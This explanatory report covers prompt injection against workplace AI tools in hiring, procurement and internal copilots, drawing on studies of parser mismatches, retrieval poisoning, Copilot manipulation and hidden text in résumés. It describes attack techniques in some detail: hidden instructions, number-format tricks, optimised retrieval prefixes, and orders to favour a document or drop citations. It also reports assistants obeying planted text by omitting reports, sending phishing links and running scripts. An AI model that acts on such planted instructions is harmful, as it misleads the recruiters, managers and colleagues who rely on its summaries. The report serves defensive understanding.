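# Prompt injection in HR, finance and internal AI tools, and how it changes AI summaries and recommendations

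## What prompt injection is and where workplace AI tools are exposed

Prompt injection is text placed in a language model's input that makes the model depart from the task its user or developer set. Suppose a purchasing officer asks an AI assistant to summarise a supplier's offer, and the file contains an instruction for the assistant to call this supplier the safest choice and leave out the penalty clause. If the assistant complies, the officer reads a summary whose content the supplier partly chose.

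Prompt injection doesn't require an attacker to break into a company's systems. A supplier sends a file, as suppliers routinely do, and the company's own software passes the injected text (words an attacker has planted, hidden or in plain view) to a language model, the type of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models now read many such files. In a 2025 survey of 51 chief information officers of US states and territories, 82% reported that employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*. Typical uses include summarising documents and answering email, where outsiders supply much of the text.

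### One stream of text

When the officer presses the button, the software combines the developer's standing instructions, the officer's request and the contents of the offer. Larger systems first run a search step, called retrieval, which picks the files or messages that best match the request and adds those too. Everything the model receives at once is called its context. The model breaks the context into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes which token is likely to come next, then the one after that, until the summary is complete. This computation has no separate way of handling instructions. A sentence in the offer reaches the model by the same route and in the same form as one from the developer.

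Developers use markers in the context to label where the user's turn begins or where a tool's output ends. AI companies also train their models to put the developer's instructions above the user's and not to follow instructions in documents. But a model can judge where a sentence came from by its wording as well as its label. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured which has more influence in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They trained small classifiers to identify the label from a model's internal activity. The training used identical web text inside different labels, so the classifiers could learn only the label's effect on that activity. Then they gave the model text that sounded like a user's request but was labeled as tool output. In one model, the classifier rated that text 87.6% user and 9.3% tool.

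They also made 1,000 attempts to get an agent (an AI system that can take actions as well as write text) to send out private data. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model follows the injected instructions, was 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion about the source and 70% where they measured the most.

These are laboratory results, and the same paper also reports contrary evidence. In its web-page test, a plain injection worked in at most 2% of attempts against every model but one. So a model can lack a dependable boundary and still resist most crude attacks. Ye and colleagues attribute this resistance to models having learned to recognize what familiar attacks look like, which would explain why human testers who keep rewording their attempts so often succeed.

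An earlier group turned the missing boundary into a number. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, take a task s, some data d and a short extra order x, the probe. They place the probe once among the data and once among the instructions, and compare what the model g does:

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

Here D measures how far apart the two sets of likely outputs are, and E averages over many examples. A model that joins instructions and data into one input behaves identically both ways and scores zero. Nobody can compute this score exactly for a real model, so the group used probes that produce a telltale word if the model answers them. In one item, the model must judge the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the passage ends by asking what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model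 has answered the question instead of analysing it as part of the passage. Across 9,160 such items, none of the models achieved high separation.

Those models and their scores are now out of date, but one of the paper's examples still shows how an AI tool can act on a request in an email even when there is no attacker. A simulated email client was instructed only to summarise, but it sent a confirmation because a friendly message about a team-building event requested one.

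Newer assistants can still do work they find in a document even though their user never meant to assign it. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave Claude and Codex a PDF of an algebra quiz with a sixth problem that was invisible on the page but present in the text that software extracts. Both noticed something odd about the document but solved the extra problem anyway. The test was tiny and its payload harmless. The assistants had been asked for complete answers, so solving everything they found was arguably reasonable, but the person who set the task did not know the sixth problem existed.

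### Direct and indirect, orders and false facts

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the model, who types something meant to get around its limits. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's instructions are in material the model reads, such as a file, email or web page, and the user is the victim. Nearly all prompt injection threats to hiring and finance departments are indirect. These attacks take no technical finesse, since a plain text file can carry one, as Microsoft pointed out in a July 2025 account of its defences.

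Prompt injections also differ in what the planted text does. Instruction injection tells the model what to do or conclude, while data injection only adds false or concealed content, such as a hidden list of skills in a résumé. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made this distinction in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* after examining almost 200,000 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting-software company. More than 90% of the hidden injections they found contained only data.

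Applicants may have good reason to prefer made-up qualifications to instructions aimed at the model. *ResumeShield* (2026), a paper on defending résumé screening, relays the explanation that many systems sort a résumé into fields before scoring it. A made-up qualification fits into a field for qualifications, but an instruction to the model may never reach the scoring step.

Data injection may be misnamed. A model that counts a hidden skill is treating data as data, even if the data is false or the recruiter can't see it. This matters in practice because a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would stop instruction injection, but a hidden skills list would work as well as before.

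### The name, and a comparison that misleads

The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside showed that OpenAI's GPT-3 would output a taunt instead of a translation if the text to be translated contained an instruction to do so, even when the prompt included a warning. A day later, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) classed this as a security exploit, proposed the name and compared it to SQL injection, one of the oldest attacks on websites.

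SQL injection works on sites that build database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor types. If the visitor types a fragment of command language, the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command with a blank in it and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats that text as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix for prompt injection, with one slot for instructions and another for data. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) conceded that he knew how to prevent SQL injection but had no reliable answer to prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought separate slots would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

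In early examples of prompt injection, the attacker typed into the model or an application built on it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on a real product. Text hidden from visitors to a web page could steer Bing Chat when the chatbot read the page. The paper also identified email and stored documents as routes for indirect injection, and these routes expose office software.

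In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which argues that comparing the two has become dangerous. It uses a recruiter's CV-scoring tool to show how they look alike, but objects that the comparison implies prompt injection can be fixed as SQL injection can. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so an engineer can enforce the separation. Inside a language model, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Filters, training and labels try to add a distinction that the technology lacks, and people who expect the equivalent of a parameterised query will trust those measures too much.

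He proposes a different model, the confused deputy. The term goes back to Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in the system directory that held the billing records. When a user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it, using its own permission to make a change the user wasn't allowed to make.

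An assistant with access to a company's files is in the compiler's position whenever it reads a stranger's email. A programmer can fix the compiler, but David C thinks a language model is "inherently confusable". He therefore advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, assuming that some will succeed, and considering that a language model may be the wrong tool if the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The NCSC gave similar advice on agents in August 2026, urging sandboxing (running the agent in a sealed-off environment), oversight and tight access controls (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

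"Inherently" may be too strong as a claim about every possible model. An ordinary model turns a word into the same string of numbers whether it appears in an instruction or a document. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a research design that rotates the numbers for document text so that the two differ from the start, and reports better scores for separating instructions from data. The design improves separation but does not guarantee it the way a parameterised query does.

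### Who can write into what

Anyone whose words end up in the context is a possible attacker, and in an ordinary company that is a lot of people.

| Who | Where their text enters | What they could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Job applicants | Résumés, cover letters, application forms | A higher score, an interview |
| Employees | Self-assessments, expense claims, support tickets | A kinder review summary, an approved claim |
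| Suppliers | Offers, contracts, invoices | A recommendation over rivals, silence about a bad clause, a changed payment record |
| Publishers of reports | Annual reports, market studies, web pages | A rosier summary for readers who never open the original |
| Outside senders | Emails, calendar invitations, attachments | A scam that the assistant's summary makes credible, private data |
| Insiders, or outsiders using a stolen account | Wikis, shared folders, chats | Files they cannot open themselves, altered answers to colleagues' questions |

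The evidence behind these rows varies in strength. Some comes from laboratory tests, some from vulnerabilities that researchers have shown in real products, and some from manipulation found in actual use. A proof of concept, a demonstration that an attack works, falls into one of the first two groups and is no evidence that criminals use the attack. *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, a sponsored SC Media column from August 2026, acknowledges that the most widely cited cases are still research demonstrations.

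The hireEZ résumés are evidence that applicants use prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues assume an applicant who controls everything in the file but knows almost nothing about the system that will read it. Such an applicant can't tell in advance whether an injection will work, but trying one takes very little effort.

Outside senders also use prompt injection. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that Barracuda, an email-security company, found phishing messages designed to work on both the human reader and the AI assistant. One is an invoice email that seeks a change to a vendor's payment details. Because Barracuda sells protection against such attacks, independent counts would be useful before drawing conclusions about how common they are.

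The supplier cases are more speculative. Playtech's *Prompt injection în companie*, from a Romanian technology site, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that compares several offers. One offer claims that the agent must gather the company's existing contracts for a compatibility check. Financiarul's *Un fișier-capcană poate determina agenții AI să divulge datele firmei* adds less obvious gains, such as a biased recommendation or a contract analysis that omits an unfavourable clause. Neither article presents its examples as real incidents. The rows for employees and for publishers of reports are also inferences from motive and access.

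Insiders are a difficult case because companies tend to trust content on their own servers. Playtech notes that someone may have copied outside material into a knowledge base, or changed a page from a compromised account. Real employees also have a reason to try prompt injection, because an internal copilot (an assistant connected to an organisation's own mail, files and chats) usually works with the permissions of whoever is asking. A junior employee can plant text in a shared document and wait for a director's copilot to read it, and that copilot can open whatever the director can open. The attack works like Hardy's billing file example, with the director's permissions in place of the compiler's system rights.

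### A changed answer, leaked data, an unauthorised action

What a successful injection can do depends on what the assistant can access. As Financiarul points out, injected text abuses permissions the company has already granted, without creating new ones.

Data can leak when an assistant can both read private information and send it out. Willison's "lethal trifecta", which the SC Media column discusses, is the combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication in a single system. A copilot that reads incoming mail, searches company files and can produce working web links may have all three, even if no one considered it risky.

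Prompt injection can cause an unauthorised action only if the AI is an agent with tools. Microsoft describes an assistant that sends phishing links to the user's colleagues. The messages would pass the standard checks for forged senders because they come from the user's account. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, stresses that the damage can come from a chain of individually permitted steps, and that an agent with memory may act on planted text weeks after reading it.

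This report is mainly about prompt injections that change an assistant's answer. Such an attack can work whenever the assistant reads the injected text and a person believes the result, even if the assistant has no tools and cannot send data outside the organisation. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that a model people rely on to read their documents can hide a source or summarise it wrongly in a confident tone. They noted that the risk grows when the original is long or hard to check, which is also when people most want a summary.

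Security practice is also less prepared for injections that skew a summary. Microsoft counts an indirect injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, and gives leaked data and unintended actions as examples. This is defensible, because people put documents in the context to influence the output. But a summary that is slightly too favorable to one supplier could easily fall outside the rule.

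Limiting permissions, the usual remedy, also does little to protect a tool that ranks bids. David C recommends a principle from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. This meaningfully restricts an agent that can send mail or open archives, but a bid-ranking tool has hardly any privileges to lose. It only writes the ranking, and it cannot do that without reading what the bidders wrote.

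## How planted text travels from a file into an answer

Before a model can rank a supplier's bid, a converter extracts the words from the file and discards most of the formatting. If the assistant works from a large collection of documents, a search then picks a few passages. The software combines the text with the instructions and the question, the model writes an answer, and a person or another program acts on it. Whoever wrote the file can influence all of these steps, sometimes without putting any instructions in it.

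### Why people and parsers see different documents

When a purchasing officer opens a file in Excel, they see a laid-out page, but the model usually doesn't. A separate program, called an extractor or parser, converts the same file into a string of characters, which enters the model's context. An application could instead turn each page into an image for a model to read, but extraction is roughly a hundred times cheaper, according to Li (2026) in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*.

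A modern Office file is a compressed bundle of linked parts. One part holds the main text, and others hold content such as footers, comments and number formats. An extractor's programmers must decide which parts to read, whether to apply the display rules, and how to order words that the page arranges in two dimensions. Their choices often differ from the ones Microsoft's programmers made for Office.

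Li gives the example of a budget spreadsheet whose total is stored as 1,000,000. An ordinary Excel format displays figures in thousands, so a manager who opens the file sees $1,000. Widely used extractors ignore the format and output 1,000,000, so the assistant summarises a different figure from the one the manager approves.

To find out how common such differences are, Li put unique marker strings in many places in test files, ran ten popular extractors on them and searched the output for the markers. In 31 places, at least one extractor's output differed from what a person sees in the normal view, with hidden text included in 19 and visible text missing in 12. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors output stored values instead of displayed ones, and four of the five PowerPoint extractors put text boxes out of reading order.

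A company can't simply refuse files with these features. In Li's sample of 2,229 real documents, 71% of presentations had speaker notes, 56% of Word files had footers, and 7% of spreadsheets displayed a value materially different from the stored one.

PDFs have a similar gap between what people see and what software reads. A PDF holds instructions for drawing characters on the page and, separately, information for converting them to text, which lets people search, copy and use screen readers. The PDF standard does not require the converted text to match the drawn characters. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, built test files around 25 ways the two can differ. All seven commercial AI services they tested in March 2026 were vulnerable to at least 12 of the 25, and the most vulnerable service to 21.

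In some of these files, all the text is visible on the page, but the extractor recovers different characters or a different order, so a filter that looks for hidden text has nothing to remove. An attacker who does hide text only has to put instructions into a version of the document that the system processes and the user doesn't inspect, according to *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark for hidden prompts. The hidden skills lists in the hireEZ résumés also rely on the system processing text that the user doesn't inspect.

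### The route matters as well as the model

Li also built five kinds of doctored Office file and, in October 2026, gave them to eight products with ordinary requests, such as to summarize the file. In 64% of 400 trials, the product adopted the false reading without mentioning any discrepancy. At both Anthropic and Google, the chat assistant failed much more often than the programming agent. Claude's chat assistant failed in 80% of trials and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in 24%. Google's Gemini chat assistant failed in every trial and its programming agent, Antigravity, in 22%.

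The more resistant agents unpacked the file and inspected its parts instead of relying on a standard extractor. In Notion, a document application that lets users choose the underlying model, one model resisted all five attacks because it used an image of the page as well as the extracted text. All five attacks succeeded against two other models that used only the text.

Reading page images instead of extracted text would stop many of these attacks if products did it consistently. Liu and Ming found that Gemini's web chat withstood all 25 tricks in files of up to 80 pages. At 120 pages, with the doctored page at the end, 21 of the 25 worked. They infer that the service switches to extracted text for long files, perhaps to save money. The user gets no notice of the change.

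These vulnerabilities were shown in real products, but neither paper offers evidence that criminals use them. Li tested only a few documents per attack, and a vendor can change its file handling at any time. Li distinguishes the attacks from prompt injection because none of the files contained an instruction. A hidden false certificate still fits the definition of data injection. The budget spreadsheet is a borderline case because the attacker adds no words to it.

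### What disappears with the formatting

Even an extractor that keeps every word usually loses the text's size, colour and position, so a sentence that a web designer hid in a comment looks like any other sentence in the output.

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, tested whether this loss affects what models do. They asked 13 models to summarise real web pages containing 100 distinct injections, giving them each page in four forms. The models followed the injected text in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with the page's HTML code, 1.1% with a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it, and 0.2% with the server's complete raw response.

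The raw-response figure makes the models look more resistant than they are. In 25.8% of those runs the model produced an error, mostly because the input was too long, and a model that can't summarise a page can't follow instructions planted in it either. HTML runs had a similar problem, with errors in 20.3% of them. The snapshot is a fairer comparison because only 3.5% of those runs failed, and the models still followed less than a third as many injections as on plain text. This is probably because the surviving structure helps the model recognise which text is out of place. Khodayari and colleagues tested web pages, so the size of the effect in office files is unknown.

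### Getting past the search

If a procurement officer uploads one bid and asks for a summary, planted text in the bid may reach the model without having to be selected by a search. An assistant that answers questions from thousands of emails has room for only a few passages, so it uses a search to choose them. Planted text that the search doesn't select has no effect on the answer.

Most research on this step concerns search by embedding. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. It does the same with the user's question. The system then compares the question's vector u with each passage's vector v, often by cosine similarity:

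sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The similarity score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. If the system retrieves five passages, a planted passage must score higher than the fifth-best genuine one to be included.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) was an early paper to treat retrieval of the planted text as a requirement for the attack. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual name for having a model answer from retrieved text. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then writes a passage with one part that resembles the question, so that the search finds it, and another that leads the model to the false answer. With five such passages per question in a database of 2.68 million texts, the attack succeeded for 97% of questions on one dataset. The paper's headline figure is 90%.

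Five passages are a lot to plant, and they can outnumber the genuine ones in the search results. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one passage per question and reported that its attack worked better than earlier ones.

Many experiments on instruction injection skip the search and place the injected text straight into the context. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a search would retrieve the text. The tests used 11 public document collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents, and up to 100 questions from each. For each question, the researchers planted one text containing an instruction to give a fixed answer whatever the question, then checked whether it appeared in the top five results. Without help, the planted text never did.

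The attacker then begins the planted text with a short string of words chosen only to make the text resemble the question. A program tries thousands of random strings, keeps those that raise the similarity most and uses them to generate the next batch. The attacker needs paid access to the embedding model but no knowledge of its inner workings or of the other documents. Strings of five to ten tokens got the planted text into the top five results almost every time on seven of the collections. On two harder collections, strings of about 15 tokens typically succeeded more than 80% of the time. With OpenAI's embedding model, a string cost about 21 cents per question.

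The number of genuine documents that closely matched the question mattered, because these set the score that the planted text had to beat. A company with one old memo on a subject would therefore be easier to attack on that subject than a company with fifty good documents. The overall size of the collection made no visible difference.

The attacker has to anticipate the question, but rewording it lowered the attack's success rate by less than ten percentage points on most collections. Guessing the embedding model is a bigger problem. Strings built for one small model from Alibaba's Qwen family worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model, although strings built for OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test systems that combine embeddings with other kinds of search, or that re-sort the results with a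 second model. Either could weaken the attack.

### Retrieved does not mean obeyed

The same group tested the whole path on emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They chose a user with more than 50 sent and received messages, had a model write ten questions the user might often ask, and planted one malicious email per question. The assistants ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both now old models.

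The optimised emails reached the top five search results in at least 98% of cases, but the assistant gave the attacker's fixed answer in only 0 to 16%, depending on the model and the version of the attack. Placing the text directly in the context did no better (4% and 0%), so the search was not the limiting factor. When the goal was instead to send a phishing link to all of the user's contacts, GPT-4o did so in more than 90% of attempts. It ran a malicious script in 2 to 4% of attempts as a single agent, but in up to 80% when several agents divided the work. The researchers suspect that the agent running the code trusted a script from another agent and never saw the email it came from.

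The low rate of changed answers is weak reassurance, because the attacker in this test had the crude goal of getting the same blunt answer to every question. Getting a false number into an otherwise accurate answer might be easier, and this experiment didn't test that.

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier demonstration, shows that an insider may need little optimisation. It uses an imaginary clothing company on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Alice, a regional manager, writes a report showing that jacket sales are up and recommending expansion. Eve, a saleswoman, stores a false report that sales are down and the company should leave the region. Bob, the sales director, asks Copilot about jacket sales.

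When Eve's false report contained no instructions, Copilot presented both versions and linked to each document. The researchers count this as a failed attack, on the reasonable but untested assumption that Bob would become suspicious. They then added text telling Copilot to give Eve's document priority, and Copilot left Alice's report out of its answer. Another instruction made Copilot omit the citation, so Bob could not trace the claim. Eve did not need access to Alice's report. In another test, a document still affected answers after it was deleted.

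Eve's report didn't need an optimised string, because a false report about jacket sales already resembles a question about jacket sales. The barrier that Chang and colleagues describe therefore mainly stops injected text that is unrelated to the question, and does much less against false text on the same subject.

### Inside the context

To write a single summary, the model processes the assembled context once. An agent may run for many rounds, adding each tool's output to the existing context, and stored memory can carry text into later conversations.

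Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, measured how the timing of an injection affects its success on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. In tasks with four rounds, injected text succeeded 60.5% of the time when the agent first read it in round one, 15.4% in round two, 5.9% in round three and 0% in round four. They attribute the decline to the agent processing early text again before every later decision. The decline may also partly occur because the agent has no further step in which to act on text that arrives in the last round.

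### What can change in the answer

The text extracted from a file may already determine a false answer before the model starts to write. Li showed this with GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 by keeping the model and question fixed and changing only whether the extracted text came from a doctored file or a clean one. All three models gave the false answer in every trial with the doctored text and the correct answer in every trial with the clean text.

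Claude Opus 5.5 checked the inflated budget total against the individual items. The extractor had ignored the number format on those as well, so they added up to the total, and the model confirmed a figure a thousand times larger than the one on the manager's screen.

| Change | Office example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A fact replaced | A $1,000 budget becomes $1,000,000 in the summary | Li, in real products |
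| A fact omitted | A summary of a pump manual leaves out the pressure limit in the footer | Li, in real products |
| A score raised | A weak bid gains seven points from certificates the bidder never earned | Studies of AI-assisted peer review that *CrackedPDFs* cites found altered scores |
| Options reordered | The second-best supplier appears first in a comparison | Indirect: Li reversed who owes what to whom in a contract clause |
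| A source given undue authority | A colleague's false memo overrides the official sales report | RoyChowdhury and colleagues, in a real product |
| A warning invented | An authorised transfer appears as unauthorised | Li, in real products |

One attack can cause several of these changes. Eve's document replaced the sales figures, displaced the genuine report and was treated as more authoritative than it should have been. Khodayari and colleagues found a similar attempt to gain undue authority on a real website, where hundreds of pages carried instructions for AI systems to treat the page as the authoritative source on its subject and to trust no other.

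Omissions are especially hard for a reader to catch. Every sentence in the summary of the pump manual can be true, with no sign that the limit is missing. A reader might at least question a replaced figure, because it appears on the page.

### When a changed score changes a decision

Finally, a person or a program acts on the answer. Wen and colleagues distinguish injections that make an agent take different actions from those that corrupt the data it uses while taking the right actions. A raised score is an example of the second kind. The recruiter follows the procedure and invites everyone above the cutoff, including candidates who don't belong there.

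Suppose a tool passes every case that scores at least t, and planted text can raise a score by d points. A case that already scored t or more would have passed anyway. A case below t − d still fails. The decision changes only for a score s in the band between:

t − d ≤ s < t

In a hypothetical pool of 200 applicants, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the cut-off is 80, and an injection could add 5 points to any applicant's score. Only applicants scoring from 75 to just under 80 could reach the cut-off because of it. That is a twentieth of the scale, or about 10 people. For the other 190, the injection would change the score but not whether they pass.

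Real scores may not be spread so evenly. If 60 of the 200 applicants were evenly spaced between 70 and 80, the same 5 points could lift 30 of them over the cutoff. An average shift in scores is therefore a poor measure of harm unless one also knows how many cases lie just below the cutoff.

It also matters whether places are limited. In the even spread, about 40 people score 80 or more. If the company has exactly 40 interview slots, an applicant who rises from 77 to 82 takes a slot from an honest applicant who scored just over 80. If all 200 applicants gained the same 5 points, their order would stay the same, apart from some crowding at the top of the scale, and nobody would benefit.

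A shift of 5 points is also harder to detect than a shift of 50. A recruiter who sees a score of 98 beside a thin résumé will probably open the file. An 82 instead of a 77 looks like an ordinary judgement, since two careful people could disagree by that much. These applications normally sample their responses, so the score may vary a little between runs on the same file, and running the tool again may not show whether the score was manipulated.

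A large error can still go unnoticed if the person who reads the answer never sees the original. The $1,000,000 budget would startle the manager who opened the spreadsheet, but not necessarily a colleague who had only the summary. Li considers the risk greatest when one person inspects the file and another acts on the model's output. A small error can go unnoticed even when the same person sees both. A recruiter with the résumé and the score would have to assess the applicant from scratch to suspect that 82 should have been 77.

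## Résumé screening and other HR decisions

The best evidence that people use hidden text against office software in real life comes from hiring. Applicants control every part of the file they send, and recruiters often let software do the first round of screening. Most of this evidence concerns what applicants try, and only simulations have shown what effect their attempts have.

### What the hireEZ résumés contain

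Zhang and colleagues studied 196,682 résumés, of which an automatic detector flagged 2,030 for hidden text meant to influence screening. It flagged 993 (1.19%) of the 83,277 résumés from a hireEZ product that matches candidates to jobs, a collection covering July 2024 to November 2025. It flagged 1,037 (0.91%) of the 113,405 from applicant tracking systems, the databases in which employers keep applications. That collection went back to July 2019.

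Only 9.5% of the flagged résumés in the first collection and 4.3% in the second, or about 94 and 45 files, gave the model instructions. Together, these files make up 0.07% of all the résumés. The rest of the flagged résumés hid only data, most often a list of skills, but sometimes work experience, credentials or requirements copied from the job advertisement. The researchers found none of the machine-optimised strings common in laboratory work.

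In the tracking systems, the share of flagged résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the matching product, the share fell similarly, from around 1.5% to around 1.0%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection drove the rise and fear of getting caught drove the fall, but their data can't confirm either explanation.

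*Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, a Duke University article (Kingery, 2026), reports that the number of flagged résumés rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. The rate could still have fallen, but only if the product was handling about ten times as many résumés by the end. The rise therefore mostly reflects the volume of applications. It still matters to whoever checks the flagged files, but it doesn't show that applicants became more inclined to cheat.

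### How the detectors work, and how far to trust them

The researchers built two detectors. The first uses fixed rules to flag text that is too small to read, is too close in colour to its background, or leaves almost no mark on the rendered page. About 2% of résumés trigger a rule. A language model then reads only the flagged excerpts and classifies them as likely manipulation or a likely accident. The second detector turns the pages into images and gives a vision model both the images and the extracted text to check for words a human reader wouldn't see. It takes about 25 seconds and costs 1.3 cents per résumé, compared with 1.35 seconds and a hundredth of a cent for the first.

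Both detectors processed 62,029 résumés from the matching product, and the researchers checked samples of the results by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Hidden manipulation confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rule-based detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Image comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Precision is the share of flagged résumés that were flagged correctly. It was 86.1% for the rule-based detector, or (517 + 0.60 × 276) / 793, and 92.7% for the image comparison, or (517 + 41) / 602. Most of the rule-based detector's false positives came from decorative text, unusual headers and watermark fragments left by conversion software. The image comparison sometimes flagged plainly visible text as hidden.

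All the prevalence figures come from the rule-based detector. Zhang and colleagues call them conservative lower bounds, but they include false alarms. If the 86.1% precision holds for both collections, about 1,750 of the 2,030 flagged résumés are genuine cases, or 0.9% of all résumés. Finding no hidden text in 100 unflagged résumés is also weak evidence that the detectors miss little, because even if 3% of the unflagged résumés contained it, a random hundred would include none about one time in twenty. This method therefore finds a rate of around 1%, but the true rate could be a good deal higher.

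Three general-purpose injection detectors did very badly on the same material. In a test on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which had confirmed hidden text, PromptArmor caught seven of the 100, with five false alarms. PromptGuard caught five, with six false alarms. DataSentinel caught 87, but it flagged nearly every résumé.

A hidden skills list reads just like a visible one, so a program that sees only the extracted text can't tell them apart. Long résumés also make detection harder, because a short planted line is easily lost in pages of ordinary career history. PromptArmor caught only seven of the 100 résumés, but it may have worked better than that suggests. It was designed to detect instructions, and if the 100 résumés had the same mix as the rest of the matching product, only nine or ten contained one. The seven it caught could be most of those.

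### Do hidden keywords count as prompt injection?

An applicant who hid a list of programming languages in a résumé in 2019 was trying to fool a keyword search. This wasn't prompt injection, because hardly any employer used a language model to read résumés then. Zhang and colleagues still count such cases because the hidden text is relevant to hiring. By late 2025, the rate of hidden text in the applicant tracking systems had returned to its level before ChatGPT, which suggests that much of what the study measures is the older practice of hiding keywords.

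There is a good argument for counting older hidden skills lists as prompt injection. If a recruiter runs the 2019 file through a screening model today, the model will credit the applicant with skills that the recruiter can't see on the page. The hidden list diverts the model from its task of assessing what the applicant openly claims. The result is the same whether or not the applicant had a language model in mind. Nobody checked whether the skills were real, and some applicants may have hidden real ones because they ran out of space, but this matters little to the argument.

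The two kinds are best counted separately because an employer may want to know either how often applicants give instructions to its model (0.07%) or how often the software reads something the recruiter doesn't (1%).

Accounts of the study have confused the two. Kingery describes the 1% as résumés with hidden instructions, and Black Enterprise's *Job Seekers Use Hidden Resume Prompts To Outsmart AI Screeners* (2026) repeats this. By contrast, *AI Prompt Injections*, the law firm Mintz's guidance for employers, states that more than 90% of the injections "did not involve prompt injections".

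### Why other counts are so much higher

ManpowerGroup, the largest staffing firm in the United States, detects hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI, its head of data analytics told the New York Times for a 2025 article. In the same article, which The Star published in Malaysia as *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it*, the hiring platform Greenhouse estimates that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick.

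Different definitions probably explain part of the tenfold gap. ManpowerGroup counts hidden text, which could include stray template fragments and other accidents that hireEZ's language model filters out. But definitions can't explain the whole gap, because even hireEZ's first-stage rules flag only about 2% of résumés. The firms also see different applicants and may set their rules differently, and ManpowerGroup's figure is a share of "those it scans with AI", so it depends on which résumés the firm chooses to scan. Without a published method, the 10% shows little more than that one large firm finds a lot of hidden text.

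Surveys give even higher numbers. Greenhouse asked 1,200 US job seekers, and 41% said they had used prompt injections, which the company describes as hidden text designed to get past AI filters. If that figure were accurate and still only 1% of résumés contained hidden text, users would be hiding text in only about one in forty of their applications, assuming they sent as many as non-users. That seems unlikely if they thought the trick worked. More likely, many respondents took the question to include ordinary keyword tailoring, or the people who answered aren't typical applicants.

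Fortune (2025) reports from the same research that 65% of US hiring managers have caught applicants using AI deceptively. This includes reading from AI-written scripts and appearing as a deepfake in interviews, so the figure does not measure prompt injection alone.

### What one planted sentence does to a ranking

The hireEZ data contain no hiring outcomes, and the researchers did not test live systems, to avoid harming real applicants, so evidence of effects has to come from experiments. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a model rank ten synthetic résumés against a real advertisement for an IT support job. They then added one sentence to a résumé and measured how many places it gained. One version of the sentence only praised the candidate, while the other ordered the model to rank the candidate above everyone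 else, whatever the résumé contained.

In some pools, all ten candidates had five years of experience; in others, half had five years and half had ten. Each setting with a single planted sentence ran for 100 rounds on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, with the résumés in random order.

The average gains need a yardstick, because a résumé that is already second can gain only one place. Among ten equal candidates, a planted sentence that always led to first place would give an average gain of

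(0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9) / 10 = 4.5 places.

In a mixed pool that the model ranks correctly without any injection, the stronger candidates hold places 1 to 5 and the weaker ones hold places 6 to 10. The stronger candidates could therefore gain at most 2 places on average, compared with 7 for the weaker ones.

| Model | Résumé with the planted sentence | Mean gain, praise | Mean gain, order | Highest possible |
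|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | One of ten equals | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Stronger candidate | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Weaker candidate | 3.0 | 6.5 | 7 |
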